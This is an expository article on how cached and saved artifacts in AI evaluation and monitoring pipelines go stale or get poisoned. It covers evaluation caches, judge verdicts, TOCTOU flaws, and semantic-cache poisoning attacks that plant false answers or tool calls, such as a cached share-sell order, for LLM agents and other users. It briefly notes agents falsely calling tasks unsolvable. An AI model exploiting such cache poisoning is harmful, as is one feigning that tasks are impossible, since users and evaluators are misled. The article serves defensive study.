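# Stale and Poisoned Intermediate Artifacts in AI Monitoring and Evaluation

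## What oversight systems save and reuse, and how caches and checks fail

Programs that monitor or evaluate AI systems work in steps, and an *intermediate artifact* is anything they produce at one step, save, and use at a later one. It may be a model's answer, a summary of a long conversation, a grade, or a person's permission to run a command. Later steps mostly take the artifact as given, since recomputing it would defeat the purpose of saving it. An error in it can therefore carry through to the final score or alarm.

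An artifact is *stale* if it was correct when the pipeline saved it but is no longer correct when it is used. It is *poisoned* if someone planted content in it for a later reader to trust. A pipeline can also match a good result to the wrong request. Engineers have dealt with all of these problems for decades in name servers, web caches, build tools and operating systems. That work did not concern AI, so applying its lessons to AI monitors is an inference, though a fairly safe one where the monitors use the same kinds of caches and checks.

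### What one agent run leaves behind

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop, has to repair a broken login page. The example is invented, but its parts are common. The agent's *harness* is the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its state. (An *evaluation harness* also runs and grades tests.) The harness sends the first prompt and saves the model's output.

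The pipeline then searches for background material by turning the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The pipeline fetches the documents whose embeddings are nearest to the request's and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The embeddings and the retrieved documents stay in storage. One of those documents may contain a *prompt injection*, text in a model's input data that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Some services also use embeddings to avoid calling the model. They keep a *semantic cache*, which returns a saved answer when a new query's embedding is close enough to an old one's.

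After some hours the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the older part of the agent's context with a shorter summary or placeholder. The agent also writes notes to its *memory*, a store it can read in later sessions. Anthropic has built coding agents that use structured files of this kind to pass work from one session to the next. The agent needs approval from a person or a program before it accesses the live database, and the harness keeps a record of that approval until the command runs.

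Each run leaves a *transcript*, the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. A *monitor*, a program or model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions to detect problems, may follow the run live or read the transcript afterwards. A *judge*, a language model used to grade another model's output, also reads the transcript and returns a verdict. At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewer models return scores for each transcript, each with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then combines the scores of several reviewers, so a verdict becomes an input to another computation.

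Tracing the content of any of these artifacts requires *provenance*, a record of where each piece of content came from and what happened to it on the way. If a summary mixes sentences from the user, the agent and a web page, a reader can't tell them apart without it.

Cost is the most obvious reason to save model outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents attempted 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. The full set could use a billion tokens, and saving the outputs lets evaluators test a new sentence in a judge's prompt without paying for another run. UK AISI's *Caching*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, adds repeatability as a reason, since saved outputs stay the same while someone adjusts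 a scorer. Pipelines save summaries because context windows fill up, memories because sessions end, and approvals because people cannot approve the same thing every minute.

### When reuse is sound

A *cache key* is the information a cache uses to decide whether a saved result answers a new request. Two requests must share a key only if computing each afresh would give the same result.

A little notation shows what can go wrong. Let *f* be the computation, *x* a request with all that it specifies, and *w*ₛ the state of the outside world at time *s*. At time *s* somebody stores a value *v* under the key of *x*. At a later time *t* a request *x′* arrives with the same key, and the cache returns *v*. The correct answer would have been *f*(*x′*, *w*ₜ). The two agree if every link in this chain holds:

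*v* = *f*(*x*, *w*ₛ) = *f*(*x′*, *w*ₛ) = *f*(*x′*, *w*ₜ)

The first equality requires that whoever wrote *v* really ran the computation and stored the result, which an untrusted writer may not have done. The second requires that the key contain everything in the request that the result depends on. The third requires that nothing relevant in the world changed between *s* and *t*. If any of these requirements is not met, there is no longer a reason to rely on the stored answer, although it may still happen to be right.

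VirtusLab's *Securing a Shared Remote Cache*, a consultancy's handbook chapter on software build systems, makes the same distinction between the first two links. Giving two pieces of work the same key means claiming that they are equivalent. Whether a writer was allowed to publish a result under that key is a separate question, and a cache can get either one right and the other wrong.

The boundary between an incomplete key and a change in the world is not sharp, because any stale entry can be described as one whose key omits the date or the state of some remote server. The practical difference is what information the pipeline has at lookup time. It already has the version of its own instructions and can add that to the key without fetching anything, but it has to contact the server to find out whether a web page has changed.

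Language models complicate the rule because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The rule can then require only that a fresh run would have the same chance of producing each answer as the saved run did. That is not enough when an evaluation needs repeated runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several trials per task because outputs vary, and a cache that returned the first output every time would make ten trials no more informative than one. The evaluation tool described in lmms-eval's *Response Cache* avoids this by storing only deterministic responses for reuse.

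### A saved verdict and a changed rubric

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often agents had refused the cybersecurity tasks, since refusals would lower a score meant to measure skill. They had a language model sort transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. While checking the labels, they noticed that some models gave up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include giving up for these reasons, then had the language model label the transcripts again.

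Suppose instead that a pipeline stores each verdict under only the transcript's ID and the judge's name. (This pipeline and its numbers are invented.) Before the rubric change, the judge grades 200 transcripts from model A. In 20 of them the agent gave up and called the challenge unsolvable, which the judge marked "no refusal" under the old definition. After the change, someone adds 200 transcripts from model B, including 20 in which the agent also gave up, and scans all 400. The keys for A's transcripts match, so the pipeline returns their old verdicts. The results show no indirect refusals for A and 20 for B, but a fresh scan would show 20 for each.

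The second link failed because requests to grade a transcript under the old rubric and under the new one had the same key. Nobody tampered with anything, and every verdict was right under the rubric that produced it, but the apparent difference between the two models comes from scanning them on different dates.

Adding the rubric to the key fixes this, most simply as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes. One package for saving test outcomes, documented in pkg.go.dev's *cache* (2026), does this with a key that covers the evaluation's specification (including the graders), the task, the model's ID and hashes of the supporting files. The key should also include the judge model's version, since Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the entire setup whenever that model changes.

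Inspect's cache of model outputs would have passed this test, because UK AISI includes the complete prompt in the cache key, and the prompt contains the refusal rubric. The risk comes later, with finished verdicts. Inspect writes scan results to a folder beside the logs, and UK AISI says people typically revise their scanners' prompts during this offline stage. Verdicts from several versions of a rubric can then end up side by side, and an analyst who merges them needs to know which version produced each one.

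A change in grading can greatly affect a model's score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Among other faults, the grader had rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". With fixes to the benchmark and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes, so the share due to grading is unknown. Either way, a cache that kept returning the early verdicts would have badly misrepresented the model.

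### Poisoned entries in name servers and web caches

The best-known case of an untrusted writer comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. A server called a resolver looks up names for many users and caches each answer for as long as the answer specifies. In the original protocol, answers carry no proof of origin, so the resolver accepts any reply that matches the outstanding question and a few numbers sent with it, chiefly an identifier with 65,536 possible values. An outsider can therefore write to the cache by sending a forged reply that matches and arrives before the genuine one. The resolver then gives its users the wrong address until the entry expires.

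The cache key, made up of the name and the record type, does determine the right answer, but plain DNS gives the resolver no way to verify who supplied it. Resolvers now vary more of the numbers that a reply must match, which makes forgery harder but not impossible. The DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures, so a resolver can check that the data came from the domain's owner.

A web cache can serve the wrong page when its key omits part of the request that the server used to build the page. *HTTP Caching*, the IETF's internet standard, sets the minimum key as the request method plus the address requested, and many caches use the address alone. A web server, however, may also read other parts of the request, such as a header that states the visitor's language or the host name. Suppose a server copies one of those headers into the links on a page, and the cache in front of it leaves that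 header out of its key. A single request with an unusual value in that header then produces an unusual page, which the cache stores under the ordinary address and serves to later visitors. *Caching and Security*, a set of engineering notes, draws the general lesson that the key is part of the security boundary.

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, traces both DNS and web cache poisoning to a lack of access control and verification. That explanation fits DNS well but fits the web case less exactly, because the genuine server produced the page and a signature on it would have been valid. The fault was in the cache key, which left out a request header that affected the page. The server can name that header in the Vary response field, which tells caches to include it in the key, or it can stop reading the header. The same omission can cause errors without an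 attacker, such as when a visitor gets a page in somebody else's language.

Build systems, which compile software and cache the pieces, show how much a complete cache key must include. The engineering blog jmmv.dev (2025) lists three parts for the build tool Bazel: the command line, hashes of all input files (including the compiler's own files), and the configuration of the environment. Even this key can miss differences between machines, such as different versions of glibc, a basic system library, which a later jmmv.dev article gives as an example. If the key omits the version, one machine can receive compiled code that does not work with its own library. Gradle, another build tool, ignores environment variables unless the developer declares them as inputs. Each addition to a key reduces reuse because fewer requests match, so developers are always tempted to leave things out.

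The general remedy for untrusted writers is to authenticate sources and restrict who may write. VirtusLab warns against confusing authentication, which identifies who made a request, with authorization, which determines what they may do. An authenticated developer should not automatically be able to publish results that others will trust. Neither control guarantees that a result is correct, since an authorized machine with a faulty setup can still store a wrong answer.

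### Expiry, and checks that come too early

When the information behind a saved result may change, the usual remedy is an expiry time. In web caching, a stored response counts as "fresh" for a set period, during which a cache may reuse it without contacting the original server. After that, the cache can check with the server whether the response is still valid, a step the IETF calls validation. Inspect keeps model outputs for one week by default. An expiry time limits how long a wrong entry can survive, whether it went stale or somebody planted it, but does not detect which entries are wrong. With a one-week limit, the refusal scan above could still have mixed two rubrics for up to seven days.

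Checks have the same problem over a shorter time. A program that checks something and then acts on the result has saved that result, even if only for a microsecond. A *TOCTOU flaw* (time-of-check to time-of-use) occurs when the thing checked changes before the program uses it. The same may happen between when a person approves an agent's command and when the command runs.

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analyzed the classic case on the Unix operating system. Some Unix programs run with full administrator privileges on behalf of ordinary users. Before writing to a user's file, such a program checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. If the name comes to refer to a different file between these two steps, the program opens a file whose permissions it never checked, possibly the system's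 password file.

Bishop and Dilger described two conditions for this flaw. The programming condition is that the code leaves an interval between a check and an action that relies on it. The environmental condition is that an untrusted user can change what a file name refers to during that interval. An attacker can exploit the flaw only when both conditions hold, so the same code can be safe on one machine and unsafe on another. Bishop and Dilger also proved that an untrusted user who can alter any one of the directories in a file's full name can redirect the whole name.

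Bishop and Dilger's prototype tool searched the source code of the mail program sendmail for suspicious pairs of calls and reported 24. Manual review ruled out all but 5, each of which could permit unauthorized actions under the right conditions. Many of the false reports involved calls that could never run one after the other. Better tools can reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because Bishop and Dilger showed that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this type.

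The next version of sendmail fixed this with a small change. When a program opens a file, it gets a descriptor, a reference that stays attached to that file even if the file's name is later pointed at another file. Where the system allowed it, the new version changed permissions through the descriptor, so switching the name no longer had any effect.

MITRE's *CWE-367* is the modern catalog entry for this weakness. It covers any resource, not just files, that a product checks before using and whose state can change in between in a way that invalidates the check. MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check, rather than after it, to keep other processes out. Rechecking after use can reveal that something went wrong. Shortening the interval between check and use makes an attack harder but does not fix the flaw, and the same applies to shortening the time limit on an approval that can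 go stale.

TOCTOU flaws can also corrupt a cache. A build tool may hash an input file to form the cache key, and the file may then change before the compiler reads it. The tool then stores the output under the hash of the file's earlier version, and the incorrect entry stays in the cache. Bazel's *Prevent broken cache entries on concurrent file changes* added a safeguard, on by default, that checks when each input file last changed.

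The strongest remedy is to combine the check and the use into a single step. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, a public listing of 1,408 vulnerabilities of this class, includes a July 2026 case in the login software Better Auth. The software checked whether a renewal token was still valid, then revoked it and issued a new one, so two simultaneous requests could both pass the check and each receive a new token. The developers replaced this sequence with one database operation that revokes the token only if it has not already been revoked, so only one request now succeeds and the other gets an error.

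## Saved model outputs and verdicts in evaluation software

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, reuses a saved model output only if the whole cache key matches exactly. UK AISI lists what goes into the key:

- the model's name and the web address of the service that runs it
- the prompt, meaning the whole message history so far
- the number of the *epoch*, Inspect's term for one of several repeated runs of a task
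- the generation settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words
- the tools the model may use, and any rule about which one it must choose

Because the cache key includes the message history, Inspect checks each model call in an agent's run against the cache separately. If a tool returns something new at the fifth step, even just a different timestamp, later requests no longer match the saved ones and Inspect has to call the model again.

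Users can add labels called scopes to the key to separate otherwise identical requests. UK AISI's example uses the role "attacker" and the team "red". Users can also replace the default expiry time of one week with anything from seconds to years, or turn expiry off. UK AISI's *inspect cache* commands can delete all expired entries or everything saved for one model.

### Ten repeats from one saved output

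The key includes the epoch number because the usual standard error for a success rate *p*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), assumes that the *n* runs are independent. Suppose a model solves a task 60% of the time and an evaluator runs the task ten times. If the runs are independent, the most likely result is six successes, which the evaluator reports as 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15.5 percentage points.

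Now suppose the cache ignores the epoch number. The first run calls the model and the other nine receive copies of its output. All ten succeed (a 60% chance) or all ten fail (a 40% chance), so the evaluator reports either 100% or 0%. In both cases *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The real uncertainty is that of a single run, √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 49 percentage points. The formula would give zero whatever the model's true success rate, so the reported error bar contains no information.

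A better formula for the confidence interval doesn't help. The Wilson interval, which Inspect has offered since September 2026 according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Its 95% interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten runs and 0% to 28% for ten failures, and neither contains the true rate of 60%. If the evaluator enters the real number of runs, which is one, the intervals become 21% to 100% and 0% to 79%, and both contain the true rate.

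With many tasks, the damage from copied outputs depends on how the evaluator combines the results. By default, Inspect averages each task's epochs before computing anything else. For 100 tasks like this one, each with ten epochs, the standard error over the 100 averages is about 1.5 points if the runs are independent. If the outputs are copied, every average is 0 or 1 and the standard error is about 4.9 points, which is correct for 100 real runs. An analyst who pools all 1,000 results as if they were separate runs gets about 1.5 points in both cases, which is about three times too small when the outputs are copied.

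Averaging does not protect measures that depend on the repeats differing. Inspect can also estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the chance that all of them do. For ten independent attempts at this task, the chance of at least one success is 99.99% and the chance of ten successes is 0.6%. If the ten attempts were copies of one output, both chances would be 60%. Someone using such copies to test whether a model can ever carry out a dangerous task would badly underestimate its ability.

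Inspect avoids all this by caching each epoch separately, unless the user turns that off. But the separation works only within one evaluation. If someone repeats the whole evaluation the next day with the cache on, each epoch gets the output saved from the same epoch of the first run, so the two evaluations agree perfectly and the second adds no evidence.

### Faults in Inspect's cache

Several bugs that UK AISI has fixed concerned what the key should include. In March 2025 a new version gave every message a random ID. The ID became part of the message history and therefore of the key, so identical prompts stopped matching until UK AISI fixed the bug the next day. In September 2026 UK AISI removed a timeout setting from the key because it has no effect on the model's answer. Including too much in the key wastes money but does not cause wrong answers to be returned.

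A cache can return the wrong entry when its keys include too little information. An October 2025 fix to Inspect made every model call use the cache entries of its own epoch. A fix a year later changed how Inspect reuses files uploaded to Google's models. Inspect had recognized repeated uploads by their bytes alone, so it could send a file labeled with the type declared for an earlier upload. It now also requires the file type and account to match.

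A more serious mismatch could occur when Inspect retried an interrupted set of evaluations. Inspect reuses the samples (test questions) it has already completed, but for some datasets it used to number the questions by their position after a random shuffle, so the same number could refer to a different question on the retry. UK AISI writes that this "silently corrupted" retries on the affected datasets. Since August 2026, each question has kept the same number.

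Two bugs fixed in October 2026 involved cache entries that users had set never to expire. The first gave these entries the default expiry of one week in sets of evaluations, so somebody who wanted to freeze a model's outputs for a long study could have received new ones after seven days. The second changed "never" to one week when Inspect read the setting back from a log, though the cache itself was unaffected. A reader of that log would have concluded that no output was more than a week old, when some could have been months old.

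Inspect also cached answers that a provider's content filter had cut off. Users can set an agent to retry after a refusal, but with caching on, each retry returned the cached refusal. In August 2026, UK AISI changed Inspect so that it no longer caches these outputs. The changelog does not include the number of evaluations affected by any of these bugs.

### Two other designs

lmms-eval, a tool for testing models that handle images and other media, avoids the problem of repeats by reusing only deterministic answers. It treats a request as random if the temperature is above zero, if sampling is on, or if the request asks for more than one answer. The tool still writes the answers to such requests to an audit log, marked as non-deterministic. Requests for the probability of a given answer always count as deterministic.

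Its key identifies a question by the task's name, the question's ID and a hash of the task's configuration. For ordinary text answers, the key does not include the question itself. If a dataset's maintainers corrected a question without changing its ID, the key would stay the same and the tool would return the answer to the old wording. lmms-eval's older cache is more prone to this error because it identifies questions within a model's folder by only the task name and question ID. If someone edited the prompt, that cache would keep returning answers to the previous one.

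NVIDIA's evaluation software builds the key from the request alone. Its manual page *Caching* describes an "interceptor", a component between the evaluation and the model's service. The interceptor writes the request out as text, with its fields in a fixed order, and uses a hash of that text as the key. Any edit to the prompt or settings therefore produces a new key automatically.

The key depends only on the request, which normally doesn't include the repeat number. Ten identical requests at a high temperature would therefore share one key, and with reuse turned on, the design NVIDIA describes would produce the ten copies in the example above. The manual mentions neither an exception for random outputs nor an expiry time. Its sample request also lacks a model name. If real requests lacked one too, evaluations of two models that share a cache folder could reuse each other's answers. Evaluators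 can avoid both problems by giving each model its own folder and turning reuse off for repeated runs.

All three tools require an exact match. Caches that match by similarity add errors of their own.

### The case for saving a judge's verdicts

Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, draws on experience at the travel company Airbnb to argue for caching verdicts. The same judge's scores shifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements engineers were looking for were often only 1% to 3%. A language model wrote the reference answers, and about three quarters of them changed when it ran again on identical inputs.

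Airbnb also found that more than half of the outputs from competing versions of its system were identical strings. If a judge grades two identical outputs separately, it may score them differently, and the difference counts for or against one version. Airbnb therefore saves each score under the sample, the model's output, the judge's configuration and the metric, so that identical outputs reuse the same score and contribute exactly zero to the comparison. The saved scores also let a job that fails at example 8,000 resume from there.

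Caching scores makes them repeatable but not more accurate. Saberidokht gives an example of an unstable case in which five gradings return 0.45, 0.83, 0.52, 0.88 and 0.60, an average of 0.66. A cache keeps the first score, here 0.45, and returns it in every later comparison. If both versions being compared gave this same output, the error cancels out. If only one did, the error counts against that version every time, and rerunning the evaluation can't reveal it because the cached score never changes.

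Saberidokht objects to taking a majority vote among several gradings because the vote approaches the judge's typical opinion rather than the truth. That is correct, but a single saved verdict also reflects the judge's opinion rather than the truth, and it can be far from the judge's typical opinion. Repeated grading does show which examples get unstable verdicts, though Saberidokht considers it too expensive to use everywhere. A reasonable compromise would be to grade a random subset several times and save all the scores, so that readers can see how much they vary.

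Prompt caching lowers the cost without reusing verdicts. The provider saves its processing of the beginning of a prompt, and the model still writes a new answer. Inspect lets users mark a judge's rubric as the part to save while the item to grade changes. UK AISI reports that Anthropic charges about 25% more than ordinary input for writing to this cache and 90% less for reading from it. For a 2,000-token rubric applied to 1,000 items in quick succession, that cuts the cost of the rubric by about 90%. The judge's scores still vary, so prompt caching does not give Airbnb the stability it wanted.

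A saved verdict can also go out of date when the rubric and judge stay the same, because the harness's code for interpreting the judge's reply can change. Until July 2026, Inspect's standard graders marked an answer incorrect if they could not find a grade in the judge's reply. Now they leave the answer unscored and exclude it from the total. Suppose a judge finds 60 of 100 answers correct and 35 incorrect, and the graders can't find a grade in its other 5 replies. The old rule gives a score of 60%, and the new one gives 60 out of 95, or 63%. In September 2026, UK AISI also changed how panels of judges settle ties. A key for finished verdicts therefore needs to include the version of the grading code as well as the rubric and the judge model.

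Airbnb's figures come from product testing, but a monitor that saved its verdicts on transcripts would presumably repeat its mistakes in the same way. A transcript it had wrongly cleared would stay cleared until the cache entry expired or someone changed the cache key.

### When the model changes but its name does not

The judge's version is hard to include in a cache key if the provider does not reveal it. Many model names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. UK AISI advises using names that contain a date, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" rather than "gpt-5.5". With the plain name, Inspect would keep returning the old version's saved outputs after an update, but send any prompt not yet in the cache to the new version. If 700 answers came from the cache and were 70% correct, and 300 came from the new version and were 80% correct, the reported score of 73% would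 not measure either version's accuracy.

DeepSeek, for example, retired its model V4 Flash, and UK AISI noted in September 2026 that requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" now go to the newer V4.1 Flash. The note documents the change but does not measure its effect on scores.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested several open models, whose weights anyone can run, through different providers. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Every model's scores differed between providers, even when averaged over four runs. Some of the gaps came from rejected requests, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers, and from replies that providers cut short. In one case, the setting for how much the model should reason did not reach the provider correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A cache key would have recorded three different settings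 even though the model was in effect running with the same one each time.

Inspect's cache key includes the service's address, so it distinguishes providers that an evaluator contacts directly but not those reached through a service such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests from one address to many providers. UK AISI has changed Inspect so that OpenRouter can keep all requests from one sample with the same provider, but different samples may still go to different providers.

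Epoch AI compared providers, so its results show that a model's name does not determine what answers a request. They do not show how often models silently change over time. Measuring that would require sending the same prompts to the same name at intervals, with the cache off. Epoch AI notes that existing methods can detect some altered deployments, but they need a correctly installed local copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders do not have for closed models. Outsiders can still rerun a small fixed set of prompts before relying on old cache entries, and clear the cache if the answers have shifted by more than the usual variation.

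### Deliberate poisoning

There appears to be no public report of anyone deliberately poisoning an evaluation cache. The lmms-eval manual has a heading called "Poisoning prevention", and the tool's tests cover it, but the term there refers to accidents. lmms-eval does not save a response that is missing, blank or, for probability requests, in the wrong format. These checks keep a failed call from becoming a permanent answer, but they would not catch a false answer in the right format.

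UK AISI has fixed some weaknesses in Inspect that an attacker might have used. Before October 2026, an unsafe model name could make Inspect's cache read, write or delete files outside its folder. Inspect now refuses to cache under such names. In the same month, UK AISI stopped Inspect from importing files named in a saved log when someone recomputes the log's scores, which matters when the log comes from somebody else. The changelog contains no report of anyone exploiting either weakness.

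Inspect stores its cache among the user's own files by default, so planting an entry would normally require access to the user's account. lmms-eval can merge the results of many jobs into one shared cache. It locks the cache during each merge so that jobs do not overwrite each other's work, but the lock does not verify that a job's answers came from the model.

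## Semantic caches that return one question's answer to another

A semantic cache can answer "who was john adams wife?" with the answer saved for a question about her name. This saves more model calls than exact matching, but it weakens the second of the equalities that make reuse sound. When exact keys match, the two requests agree in everything the key lists, whereas a semantic cache only estimates that they need the same answer.

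Wu and colleagues describe how a lookup works in GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache:

1. An embedding model computes the new question's embedding.
2. The cache finds the stored questions with the nearest embeddings (five of them in Wu and colleagues' tests). The usual measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
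3. A second, more accurate model scores how similar each of these candidates is to the new question.
4. If the best score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, the cache returns the answer saved with that candidate.
5. Otherwise the language model answers the new question, and the cache stores the question and answer as a new entry.

By default, GPTCache holds at most 1,000 entries and drops the oldest or least recently used to make room. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its default threshold as 0.7 rather than 0.8, so operators should check their own configuration. The semantic caches of AWS, Azure and Alibaba use only the embeddings, without the second model. Semantic caches can also store generated code, retrieved documents or an agent's tool calls.

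### Wrong answers without an attacker

Similar questions can need different answers. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) give the example of one customer who asks how to pause a subscription and another who asks how to cancel one. To measure how often a cache reuses the wrong answer, they replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache that started empty. They counted a reused answer as wrong if the benchmark put the old and new questions in different groups. The percentages below are shares of all requests.

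| Threshold | Chats answered from cache | Chats answered wrongly | Searches answered from cache | Searches answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

These error rates are overestimates, because the benchmark often put differently worded versions of the same question in different groups. One person checked a sample without seeing the benchmark's labels. Xin and Abouelseoud used this check and a language model's classification to estimate that, at similarities of 0.97 or more, 82% of the chat answers and 88% of the search answers that the benchmark marked wrong were usable. That reduces the errors at a threshold of 0.97 to about 0.9% of chat requests and 0.6% of search requests. At lower similarities, the benchmark also marked some wrong answers as correct. Applying the labeling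 error rates found there to the top row of the table gives roughly 7% wrong answers for chats and 22% for searches, but each labeling error rate comes from only 25 hand-checked pairs.

*TweakLLM* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for GPTCache on pairs of questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits would not properly answer the user's question. With one comparison model and a threshold of 0.97, this falls to 3%, but the cache finds only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused.

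No fixed similarity threshold suits all traffic. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, set limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of queries that receive a wrong answer, and tested each limit on five streams of queries. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 stayed within the limit in only 9, 9 and 10 of the 15 combinations of limit and stream, and the worst error rate was ten times the limit. Setting the threshold from the first 10% of a stream also failed on a stream where the topics arrived one after another, with an error rate more than 11 times the 1% limit.

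Cui and colleagues' own design, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations, partly because it continually audits its cached answers. It sends a random share *φ* of cache hits to the language model and records whether the cached answer would have been wrong. If *A* audits find a wrong answer, users have received an estimated *A*(1 − *φ*)/*φ* wrong answers. With *φ* at 5%, that is 19 for each wrong answer found in an audit. The estimate is right on average even when the traffic changes, because Surplus picks the hits to audit at random.

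A cache can also check doubtful hits before returning them. Xin and Abouelseoud had a small model read the new question together with the saved answer whenever the similarity fell between a lower threshold and 0.97. At the same error rate, a perfect checker would have increased the share of queries answered from the cache by up to 21 percentage points for chats and 28 points for searches. An off-the-shelf checker gained at most about 3 points on the chats, and on the searches it did worse than adjusting the threshold alone.

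Training the checker on earlier examples from the same traffic improved both results. However, the trained checker judged hits less well than the untrained one on three and a half years of customer-support messages to the cable company Comcast. It had gone stale, since 1.0% of the doubtful hits in the training period were reusable, compared with 5.2% in the later test period.

Even a perfect match can return an outdated answer. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, therefore add a condition about time. Their cache, FreshCache, reuses an answer only if the questions are similar enough and the estimated chance that a source page has changed is at most 10%. In its simpler version, the estimate for an answer of age *t* is

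1 − 2^(−1.5*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life of that kind of content, and the factor 1.5 allows for answers going out of date faster than single pages. The half-lives that Mansoor and colleagues fitted to real web pages were 22 days for timeless facts, 15 hours for financial and other news, and 3 hours for live scores and prices. With the 10% limit, an answer can therefore be reused for about 2.2 days, 91 minutes and 18 minutes respectively.

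The time condition cut the share of cache hits with changed source pages by 11.6 percentage points compared with similarity alone. However, a language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 confirmed changes affected whether the answer was correct.

### Answers planted for other users

When many people share a semantic cache, anyone who can ask a question can also write to the cache, because each unmatched question creates a new entry. Wu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could exploit this to plant answers for others. In each attempt, they picked a target question at random, with 1,000 other questions already in the cache. They tried to store a false answer under a question whose embedding was close to the target's, then asked the target question. They counted the attempt as a success if a language model judged that the reply conveyed the planted answer.

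Over 500 attempts per setup, the average success rate was 88% for text and 81% for generated images on GPTCache, 82% on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. Wu and colleagues ran the cloud tests only on their own deployments, so no other customers received the planted answers. When they tried 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions on GPTCache, 95.7% of the rewordings returned the planted answer in one setting and 70.0% in another.

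Existing filters did not reliably detect the poisoned queries. Wu and colleagues measured them by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged queries that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious queries that are flagged). A filter for unnatural text averaged 0.37, a defense that rewords incoming queries averaged 0.53, and a vote among three prompt-injection classifiers averaged 0.50. All three defenses examine each query on its own, and many of the poisoned queries looked ordinary.

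Wu and colleagues' own defense uses a language model to measure how unlikely the cached answer is as a reply to the new question. It reached an F1 of 0.87 and works best on factual questions, where a planted answer tends to stand out. If someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, a planted recommendation of an obscure brand is a plausible reply, so the check may miss it.

Several features of real caches limit the threat. A planted entry competes with genuine ones, so the attack succeeded less often when the cache already held questions very similar to the target. A busy cache with room for 1,000 entries also soon drops a planted one. Entries in Alibaba's cache expire after ten seconds by default, but an attacker can plant the answer again, and Wu and colleagues estimate that keeping it in place for a day would cost about 90 US cents. Raising the threshold made little difference until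 it passed 0.95, where the attack began to fail but the cache also became less useful.

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to all the developers concerned. Alibaba confirmed the risk and agreed to add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Azure said they were still investigating.

### Tolerance for rewording against resistance to collisions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the cache key itself. Exact caches use hashes that change completely and unpredictably when one character of the text changes, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Different texts therefore almost never share a key, and a near miss does not help locate a match. A semantic cache needs the opposite property, because a reworded question must have a key close to the original's. A similarity threshold loose enough to accept unforeseen rewordings can also accept different questions.

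Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on errors. Let *h* be the share of requests that the cache matches to an entry, and *c* the share for which that entry's answer is right. Then

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − *c*/*h*

If the answer is right for 20 of 100 requests but the cache returns it for 30, at least 10 of those 30 hits are wrong. When *h* is no larger than *c*, the bound is zero or negative and gives no information. The proof therefore shows only that overly loose matching must cause errors, and the evidence that an attacker can defeat a strict cache comes from experiments.

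In those experiments, ordinary questions retrieved a planted entry from GPTCache 86.9% of the time with one version of the attack and 83.1% with another that sent fewer requests to the target. The replies followed the planted instruction 81.1% and 77.1% of the time. Retrieval rates for the two versions were 80.6% and 78.2% on AWS, and 88.3% and 86.7% on Azure. The sample was only 50 ordinary questions.

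The damage can be greater when an agent uses the cache. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report a hit rate of 90.6% in a test with saved tool calls. The agent's correct tool choices fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and its correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the cache returned a saved order to sell 5,000 shares.

Adding secret text to every question before embedding it lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache prevents planted answers from reaching other people, but removes most of the benefit of caching because one person rarely asks the same thing twice.

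### Accepted queries and valid queries

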